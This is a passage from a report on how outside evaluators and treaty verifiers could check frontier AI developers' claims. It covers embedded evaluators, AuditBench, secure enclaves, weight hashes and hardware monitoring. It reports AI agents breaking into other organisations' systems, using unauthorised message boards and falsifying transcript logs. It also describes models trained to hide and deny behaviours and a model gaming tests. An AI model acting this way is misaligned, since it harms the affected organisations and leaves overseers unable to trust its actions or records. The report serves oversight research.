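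OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators had the right to say whether important redactions remained unexplained, and reported that none did. One redaction they noted concerned how the internal model had been trained. This arrangement is better than leaving redactions undisclosed because readers know roughly what is missing, but they still cannot judge whether it would have changed their view of the incident.

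### When an honest developer does not know

OpenAI took at least a week from the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models had carried out the hack, according to The Decoder. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, and its forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

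Suppose that a treaty had required developers to declare every intrusion by their models into someone else's computers, and that OpenAI had filed its declaration on 12 July, while the attack was under way. OpenAI would have declared no intrusions, and its managers would have sincerely believed that this was true. Skill at spotting liars would not have helped an inspector who interviewed them that day.

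Companies other than OpenAI have also had this problem. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests that should have been sealed off from the internet, and that these incidents initially went undetected. One of Meta's models also reached the internet from a misconfigured test and compromised another company's systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI, counts the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents that he says show a "loss of control". No court has yet examined that figure.

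A verifier who finds a false declaration therefore cannot conclude that the developer lied. This protects honest companies, but a dishonest one that ran a forbidden training job could blame its AI agents, and the claim would no longer sound absurd. A treaty could make developers answerable for what their systems do, whether or not anyone intended it. It could also require controls that would reveal such activity, and treat their absence as a violation in its own right.

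The agents falsified some of the transcript entries, which is a further difficulty because auditors normally treat activity logs as evidence of what happened and usually worry about tampering by staff. A verification-based regime would need records from equipment that neither the developer's staff nor its models can change.

Rogue agents could also make a computing declaration wrong. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to test whether agents can obtain computing that nobody granted them, since an agent with its own supply could keep running without anyone knowing. They knew of no one who had tried this kind of assessment of security controls and permissions, and they expect developers to be reluctant because it would expose sensitive security details.

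### The promises of September 2026

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He argued they were key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

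These promises left the terms open. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

- Developers should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and payment should not depend on the findings.
- Each developer should host several evaluation organisations, which should be free to say where they disagree.
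- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company could redact only to protect certain critical interests, and only for a limited time.
- Evaluators should have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

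Under these conditions, the public would no longer have to assume that an evaluator was free to report bad news or that the company would pass it on. The access condition still depends on the company's senior risk staff knowing about everything important, and at OpenAI in July they evidently did not.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. If a developer claimed, for example, that its monitors would notice a model trying to interfere with the training of its successor, the evaluators would look for evidence that the monitors would miss it. A developer that has made a specific claim has less room to substitute an easier question, and readers can tell exactly what a favourable report supports. However, the approach is better suited to checking whether a developer's claims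 are correct than whether they are complete, because a developer will make no claims about a project it is hiding. Apollo Research designed the approach for the risk that models covertly subvert their developers, and presents it as a minimal starting point.

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, recommend starting with monitoring of internal agents, security controls on those agents, and model alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intended). Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond to the findings, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or, eventually, to a government.

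With the continuous presence that Charnock and colleagues want, evaluators would no longer have to assume that a company behaves the same way after they leave. They could also compare what they are told with what they see every day, which makes a long-running lie harder to maintain. The developer would still have to consent. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers worried about their reputation could have an exit clause that lets them withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also bring back the problem of selective publication, since companies with the worst findings would be the most likely to withdraw. Requiring evaluators to announce every withdrawal would help, because readers could then treat a withdrawal as a warning.

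### Embedded assessments since October 2026

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research described its part in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce described its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The terms of these arrangements vary widely. The table also draws on reports by UA.News and ITPro, and on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

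| Developer and evaluator | Size or length | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six researchers | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic cannot block publication but may ask for narrow redactions |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them | OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to; Apollo Research may explain the limits publicly |
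| OpenAI, METR | Two assessments | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Six weeks on site | OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Not announced | Models during training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

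METR's researchers at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as the company's risk assessment teams, according to UA.News. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It may ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Readers therefore no longer have to assume that the company let an unfavourable report through.

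Readers have to trust METR because Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant, citing information about computing and training as examples of commercially sensitive material. The evaluators see such material and report their conclusions. This may satisfy an American reader who respects METR. But a Chinese verifier would want the computing and training information most of all, and would get it second-hand from an American organisation that Anthropic had admitted to its offices.

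OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an evaluator's team, and that it may withhold information from Apollo Research because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

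OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and there is a process for getting OpenAI's statement on what they learn informally. According to ITPro, OpenAI also says evaluators may receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. This is much more access than ordinary pre-release tests provided, and enough to uncover many honest mistakes.

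The limits on conversation between employees and evaluators matter most if the developer is dishonest, because an employee who knows about a hidden project is one of the few inside sources who could reveal it. Under OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research, an employee outside the approved group cannot tell the evaluators anything substantive without the company finding out.

### Who pays the evaluators

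METR and Redwood Research took no payment for their work at OpenAI, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They spent this access on the investigation, so it would be unreasonable to call it a bribe, but they depended on the developer for the means to examine it. For the second and third visits, OpenAI agreed to their request to raise the limits on how fast they could use the models. A less willing company could have slowed them down without formally refusing anything.

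Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, while non-profits in its pilot discussions would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, which appears to conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators should not do other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and acknowledges that standards for funding are not settled. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

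In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for this work. Evaluators funded by charitable donations do not depend directly on the developer, but a handful of small non-profits may struggle to keep staff continuously in every frontier company. Developers could fund more evaluators, but each would have a reason to keep its client happy. Under a treaty, a government could pay for its own inspectors, who would not be loyal to the company. They would instead be loyal to a rival state, which would give the developer a stronger reason to restrict what they see.

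Employees who speak to evaluators take risks too. OpenAI fired three people in October 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues had become afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. The open letter's protection against retaliation covers evaluators but does not mention the employees they interview.

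## Experiments and trials on access to models

Evaluators who cannot rely on employees to report problems have to find them by examining the model, and what they find depends on what access they have. Researchers have compared kinds of access by testing models with deliberately planted flaws. Companies and institutes have also tried ways to test a model without the developer or the evaluator revealing confidential information to the other. A foreign verifier would also have to establish that the model it tested is the one the developer uses.

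### What evaluators find inside and outside the model

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. Depending on the terms, black-box access can include the model's written reasoning, answers from copies saved during training, and answers from a version without safeguards. Grey-box access adds the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, some of its internal activity, and fine-tuning, which is further training on data the evaluators choose. White-box access covers all the internal activity and the gradients, which measure how the output would change if each internal number changed slightly.

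In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared black-box and white-box tools on models in which they had planted flaws. They trained versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, expressing scepticism of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked, the stronger of which also penalised confessions. Applying all four combinations to each behaviour produced 56 models.

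An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives some results across all the models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
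| Automated text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the investigator gives the model plain text without the usual chat format and lets it continue. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. The automated versions use a second AI model to try many prompts. When the agent had to devise the prompts itself, all three techniques did about as well as ordinary chat.

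The white-box tools helped only with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points.

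Sheshadri and colleagues found that extra access could make an investigating agent worse, and that the agent often followed false leads. Honesty steering, for example, adds a pattern to a model's internal activity that should make its answers more honest. The altered models' answers often described faults the models did not have, and the agent spent its time on those. In other cases, the agent misread good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. A white-box tool picked out internal features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

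The best tool also varied with the behaviour. Ordinary chat exposed one model's scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks internal activity down into features that people can interpret, raised this to 8. An activation oracle, an AI model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, raised it to 14. Automated prefilling exposed the scepticism in 15 runs without access to the internals. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped to expose this behaviour, but when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up the clue.

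Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that most black-box evaluation amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. The AuditBench models rarely confessed, but the agent often found the behaviour by watching what they did. Earlier experiments had mixed results. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, a study by Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. In another study, by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective using a mix of auditing tools. People may also make better use of internal evidence than the agent did.

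These results do not show that customers' access is enough. The agent with ordinary chat had roughly the access a person has in a chat window, and it failed in almost two-thirds of runs. The three best tools need control over the format of the model's input, and a developer can withhold that control.

A verifier facing an adversarial developer should pay most attention to results on the hardest models, because the developer could choose how to train its own. These models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Success on them averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If a regime caught violators at that rate and passed 95% of honest developers, a clean report would lower an initial 10% probability of violation only to about 8.3%.

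Even this may be too favourable, because the agent could make ten guesses, and an inspector who reported ten suspicions about every model would accuse many honest developers. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that flaws planted by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than flaws that arise over a whole training process. On the other hand, more capable agents might do better, and they tested mainly one underlying model.

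### Probabilities, further training and records

Some measurements take far fewer queries if evaluators can see the model's output probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the answers has to estimate this rate from repeated attempts. After 100 attempts, the estimate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and reducing this to 1 point takes 2,100 attempts. An evaluator who sees the probabilities can read the 30% directly from one attempt.

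Access to a model's output probabilities reduces the number of replies an evaluator needs to read, especially when the behaviour is rare. If a model writes a particular dangerous sentence once in 10,000 replies, an evaluator who reads 1,000 replies will miss it about 90% of the time. The probabilities show how likely that exact sentence is, but they are less useful when the model could express the same dangerous content in many different ways.

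Developers have a reason to hide these numbers, because Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that outsiders could use them to work out details of a model's architecture. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, think that legal agreements between developers and evaluators could plausibly deal with this risk. A contract would be a weaker deterrent for an inspector who works for a rival government.

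Test scores can understate a model's abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues expect fine-tuning to give evaluators a more reliable upper limit on those abilities. Fine-tuning is especially relevant for open-weight models and for those that customers can fine-tune, since a malicious user could do the same. Evaluators can also compare the normal version of a model with one that has no safeguards. If only the version without safeguards gives dangerous help, the safeguards are blocking that help in the normal version, and the evaluator knows to test how easily someone could get around them. If neither version helps, the model may lack the ability. Sharing a version without safeguards is risky, because a dishonest evaluator could use it to prepare a cyberattack.

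Training records help evaluators interpret a model's behavior. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. This is less impressive than it looks because the model may have been trained on a large online collection of animals drawn in TikZ. For a dangerous ability, the records could help an evaluator judge whether the model had learned a particular recipe or could work out new ones.

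Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure about training data. At the lowest, the developer lists the topics it excluded and the dual-use topics (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) it kept. At the middle level, it gives the proportion of dual-use material and estimates how much got past its filters. At the highest, it explains how it selected and filtered the data and lets evaluators run controlled searches of it. Only these searches would let a verifier check the developer's description against the data, and the developer could still have left some data out.

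Copies of the model from before and after a stage of training could partly compensate for missing records. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. A verifier could use this method to check a developer's declaration that it had fine-tuned a model only on medical questions, for example. The verifier would need both copies, but a dishonest developer might claim to have deleted the earlier one.

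Records of tests matter as well. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study by Singh and colleagues in which a frontier developer tested 27 private variants of a model on a public ranking site and published the best result. Such a score is accurate, but someone with the full record of tests would also see the other 26 results.

Evaluators need enough time to use the access they are given. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but usually cannot design new ones or repeat those that failed.

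### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A developer has a commercial reason to submit one version for evaluation and sell another, because the version that does best on safety tests may not be the one customers like most. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some of the company's cars recognised official tests from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and then changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

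As a safeguard, a developer could give the verifier a cryptographic hash of the model's weights before a test, for later comparison with the public product. The hash is a short string of characters computed from the weights, and it does not reveal them. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and there is no practical way to construct another file with the same string.

A hash of a model's weights identifies the file somebody hashed, which is not necessarily the file a server is running, so the verifier also needs attestation from the chips. Companies often compress the weights to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. The verifier would then have to test the compressed version or check how the developer made it. The hash also doesn't cover the instructions, filters and tools around the model. Charnock, Tlaie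 and colleagues note that this software can significantly affect performance even when the model has not changed.

Evaluators without access to the hardware can send the same prompts to the tested version and the public product, then check whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose the tested version refuses 90% of one kind of dangerous request and the product refuses 80%. With 200 prompts to each, a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the difference about 80% of the time. If the product refused 89%, the evaluators would need roughly 15,000 prompts to each for the same chance of detection. Weekly checks at that false-alarm rate would also wrongly flag an honest developer two or three times a year.

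This method works best when the substituted model behaves differently on a wide range of prompts. It could easily miss a model that differs only in rare circumstances, such as the AuditBench model that treated Anthropic's researchers differently. But unlike a hash, it requires little from the developer beyond continued access to the tested version, and evaluators can query the product from ordinary accounts.

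A third approach is for the verifier to take a sample of prompts and answers from the developer's servers, rerun the prompts through the declared weights on a machine that both sides trust, and check whether the answers match. The developer would also have to record the random numbers it used, since models normally choose each word partly at random. If 1% of the answers came from some other model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time. Baker and colleagues say that small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure still have to be built.

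Even with the same random numbers, an honest developer's answers will not always match exactly. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding this to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips do many additions in parallel, and the order may depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

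Most of these differences are too small to matter, but sometimes two possible next words are almost tied and a rounding error changes which one the model picks. Every later word may then be different. If this happened at one word in 1,000, about 39% of honest 500-word answers would fail an exact match.

A verifier can avoid much of this problem by checking one word at a time. At each position in the developer's recorded answer, the trusted machine works out which word the declared model would have chosen given the recorded words before it. One disagreement therefore doesn't carry over into later comparisons. Suppose the check finds a disagreement at one word in 1,000 when the developer ran the declared model, and at one word in 20 when it substituted another. Over 10,000 words, the verifier would expect about 10 disagreements from an honest developer and about 500 from a dishonest one.

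These rates are illustrative, and real ones would depend on the chips and on how similar the substituted model was. A lightly modified model might produce 15 disagreements instead of 10, which is hard to distinguish from chance. Longer samples would help, but only if the verifier knew precisely what rate to expect from an honest developer. A dishonest developer would have reason to exaggerate how much its chips vary. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation in their analysis of how a regime could work. If the developer could produce identical answers every time, the verifier would not have to allow for any differences.

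### When both sides have secrets

Bucknall and colleagues use sets to define a mutual privacy problem in evaluation. Pₘ is the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and Rₑ is the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. Pₑ and Rₘ are the same with the roles reversed. If Pₘ and Rₑ overlap, the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide. The problem is mutual if Pₑ and Rₘ also overlap.

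The owner's secrets include the model's weights, architecture, training methods and data, while the evaluator's main secret is the test. If questions leak into later training data, which often happens by accident, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of roughly half of 31 models. Questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons may also contain information that a government would not want to give a foreign company.

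Developers want to be sure that evaluators stay within the agreed limits and handle secrets safely, which is easiest to check by watching what they do. Current practice largely favours the developer. Evaluators usually send their questions through the developer's own servers, where the developer could read them. Some developers offer not to keep the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify this. OpenAI's o3 was therefore tested on a "semi-private" set of questions from the ARC-AGI benchmark rather than the fully private set.

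There is a case for telling developers more about how evaluators test their models. Anthropic once said it could have helped METR find worrying behaviour in a model if it had known more about METR's methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but think evaluators could get most of the benefit of that knowledge through better access and information. The argument for secrecy is stronger between rival states, because a developer that knows the questions could train a model to pass.

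A neutral intermediary who sees everything could solve the problem without new technology if both sides could agree on one, which might be difficult for the United States and China.

### Evaluation inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's operator cannot look into. When the manufacturer makes the chip, it builds in secret numbers from which the chip derives a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Trask and colleagues describe how two parties could use an enclave to run an evaluation:

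1. One party rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before passing control to it. The chip signs the resulting list of hashes.
3. Each party asks for this attestation and includes a fresh random number in the request, so that nobody can answer with an old report. It checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects, which it can build for itself from public code.
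4. If the model and the test have to fit together closely, each party supplies a mock version for the other to practise on.
5. The parties upload the real model, the real questions and their code through encrypted connections. They may black out secret parts of the code if those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
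7. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever party the two have agreed on, and shuts down. The temporary key disappears with it.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this purpose, tried an early version in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions.

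The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would have mattered for a commercial model. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that this trial did not protect anyone's real secrets.

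A trial with real secrets followed in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, and without Google seeing their questions. AVERI, the auditing research institute where Brundage works, used unpublished questions from the industry benchmark AILuminate on subjects that included weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these questions. AVERI's staff then decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

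The trial used one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would need at least 13 of these chips just to hold it, and Trask and colleagues say that frontier models are growing beyond trillions. Connecting many enclaves creates new ways for information to leak, for example through the timing of messages between chips. The trial did not measure how much extra computing enclaves need. The often-quoted figure of less than 5% comes from an earlier Nvidia publication.

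The trial also relied heavily on trust in Google. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer do not collude against them. Google had built the model, owned the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. Some of Google's code was also too difficult to rewrite in a form that outsiders could inspect. AVERI knew this and accepted it, which was reasonable for a cooperative trial, but a verifier that suspected Google of cheating would have had to rely on Google for evidence that it was not.

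The procedure also does not establish that the uploaded weights are the ones customers use. A developer could upload a safer model, and the enclave would test it without detecting the substitution. To rule this out, the enclave would have to report a hash of the weights, and the verifier would have to confirm that the weights on the developer's servers have the same hash. A government also might not trust attestation from chips designed by a rival state's companies.

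### Zero-knowledge proofs and supervised rooms

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the chip. The developer would first commit to a set of weights by publishing their hash. It would then answer the verifier's questions and attach a mathematical proof that those weights produced the answers. The verifier could check the proof without seeing the weights. The proof would be stronger evidence of which model gave the answers than a statistical comparison.

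However, it would protect only the developer. Bucknall and colleagues found that two proposals for auditing with zero-knowledge proofs both assume the developer can see the whole audit. They knew of no work on guaranteeing that a developer does not keep a record of the evaluator's questions. The proofs are also not yet efficient enough to use at scale, and a verifier would still need to know that the developer had committed to the right weights.

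Supervised rooms need less new technology. Evaluators work at the developer's premises, on its equipment, and leave without copies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues mention escorts, background checks, logs of every file opened and accounts that expire automatically, all of which other industries already use. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive for the developer to share directly. A verifier that did not trust the developer would need to know which AI system wrote the summary and what it left out.

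Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation "preferred but currently unfeasible" in 2025. Since then outsiders have worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is feasible at least when the developer cooperates. However, the six days at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of access to its models. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will need simpler bureaucratic procedures and technical infrastructure that can grow with demand.

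A supervised room protects the developer much better than the evaluator, because the developer owns the machines and can watch the screens. Two rivals might instead put a sealed computer in the room after both had inspected it. The verifier could load its questions and tools, the developer could load the weights, and only an agreed result would leave the computer. This combines the physical security of a room with the procedure of an enclave. The verifier could also repeat samples of the developer's work there.

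### Access that only a verification-based regime needs

A cooperative evaluator can take the developer's word for which version it is testing, but a treaty verifier would need a hash of the weights from before the test and hardware evidence that the same weights were later used to serve customers. The verifier would also need to choose its own samples of prompts and answers from the developer's servers, because the developer could otherwise leave out those from a second model. The samples might contain customers' private information, which is another reason to analyse them on a sealed machine.

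The verifier would need more control over the model than today's evaluators usually get. The AuditBench results suggest that it should be able to set the exact input format and run large numbers of prompts automatically, and should not count on access to the model's internals to make up for lacking either. To check a declaration about training, the verifier would want copies of the model from before and after each stage, with hashes that the developer had filed at the time, so that the developer could not fabricate an earlier version afterwards.

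A treaty verifier would have to keep its test questions secret, because a dishonest developer could use leaked questions to prepare a model to pass. For a trusted evaluator, secrecy is a convenience, and a leak makes its scores less accurate. The verifier would have to keep its questions off the developer's servers and run some of its checks of the public product through ordinary accounts, at times the developer could not predict.

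AVERI accepted the developer as host, cloud provider and checker of the attestation, but an international verifier could not. Each side would need to be able to rebuild the software from public code and confirm the attestation itself, on chips both had reason to trust. The verifier would also need a right to all this that the developer could not end by withdrawing consent. Export rules might restrict what a foreign evaluator could see even if the developer was willing.

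## Engineering studies of hardware that could check declared computing

Hashes and samples of answers can connect a tested model to a product, but they do not show what the rest of the developer's chips were doing. For that, evaluators today rely on the developer's own records, which its staff or its AI agents could falsify. A verifier that distrusts the developer needs evidence the developer did not produce, such as readings from a meter that the verifier owns.

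This evidence would have to support the conclusions that the developer ran the work it declared and that its chips did no other large-scale work. Baker and colleagues divide the possible sources into features built into AI chips and separate devices around them. The separate devices are mostly compatible with chips already in use, while strong built-in features may need new chips.

| Mechanism | What it measures | What it could prove | What the verifier must trust | Fits existing chips? | Readiness |
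|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Code and data that a chip loads | Which program and data produced a model or an answer | The chip's designer, factory and secret keys | Only if their present security is good enough | Limited versions on sale, with a mixed security record |
| Network taps | Data moving between machines or out of the building | That traffic matches the declared work | The taps, and that data has no other route | Yes between servers; links between single chips need redesign | Designs and a pilot |
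| Analog sensors | Electric current or power | What kind of work ran, and roughly how much | The sensors and the recordings used for comparison | Yes | Tests on single chips; simulations of data centres |
| Trusted clusters | Results of re-running declared work | That sampled work is genuine | The cluster's own chips and the random choice of samples | Yes | Pilot under construction |
| Sealed boxes with a supervising processor | A chip's activity and data transfers | That the chip stayed within agreed rules | The box and the supervising processor | Some versions | Mostly concepts |

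### Security features inside the chips

Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could extend attestation from single models to a full log of a data centre's work. When loading each job, the developer would declare whether the job was training or inference (running a finished model to answer requests) and where in memory the weights and data would be. System software protected by secure boot would compare this declaration with what the chip was running, then sign a certificate stating, for example, that a particular program and dataset produced weights with a particular hash.

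A developer could try to withhold some certificates. To prevent this, each chip could keep a count that only goes up. If the count stands at 50 and the developer hands over 49 certificates, one is missing. The chips would also check that the others in their cluster run the same protected software, because an unprotected chip could exchange data with them without logging it.

These logs could be the most precise evidence available, since every other device provides only indirect evidence, from outside the chip, of what it did. A limited open-source version already exists. But the software would need to reliably recognise a model's weights even if the developer had disguised them as something else, which is still an open research problem.

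The log is also worthless if someone can break the chip's security. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of the relevant features. Experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues favoured a separate region of the chip dedicated to security, which Nvidia's leading AI chips lacked as of 2025.

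Manufacturers can repair some flaws with an update, but others are permanent. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They still see a role for built-in features, perhaps after a regime has started with methods that are easier to install.

### Distrust of the chip's maker

A verifier may distrust the company that designed or made the chip as much as the company that uses it. A Chinese verifier in an American data centre, for example, would probably rely on signatures from chips that an American company designed.

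One way to check that chips match their official design is to take a random sample apart. Technicians strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys it. Technicians could save time by working on many copies at once, each stripped to a different depth. They would also have to check the design itself for hidden weaknesses, which would require the designer to disclose some of its most valuable secrets.

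*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues of ways to find tampering during design and manufacture. The survey concluded that no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary.

Separate devices make the problem easier because the verifier can buy them from suppliers it trusts and keep them simple. But the developer then has to worry that a foreign government's device in its data centre might be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same published design, that the developer scan the devices and take some apart, and that the devices have no internet connection.

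### Taps on the network

A network tap copies data as it passes through a cable. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, so taps inside a data centre could reveal much of the work.

The best place for a tap is on the links between individual AI chips, but these are also the hardest to reach. They carry around a terabyte a second and use proprietary hardware that manufacturers would have to redesign. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second and follow more open standards, so engineers could add taps there in existing data centres, but these taps would miss whatever happens inside a server. A tap that recorded everything on one of these server links would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep random samples or process the data as it passed.

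The verifier would then have to work out from these samples whether the cluster ran only the declared program, which Baker and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. If the chips encrypt their messages, the developer would also have to share its encryption keys, though it could restrict the keys to machines it supervises.

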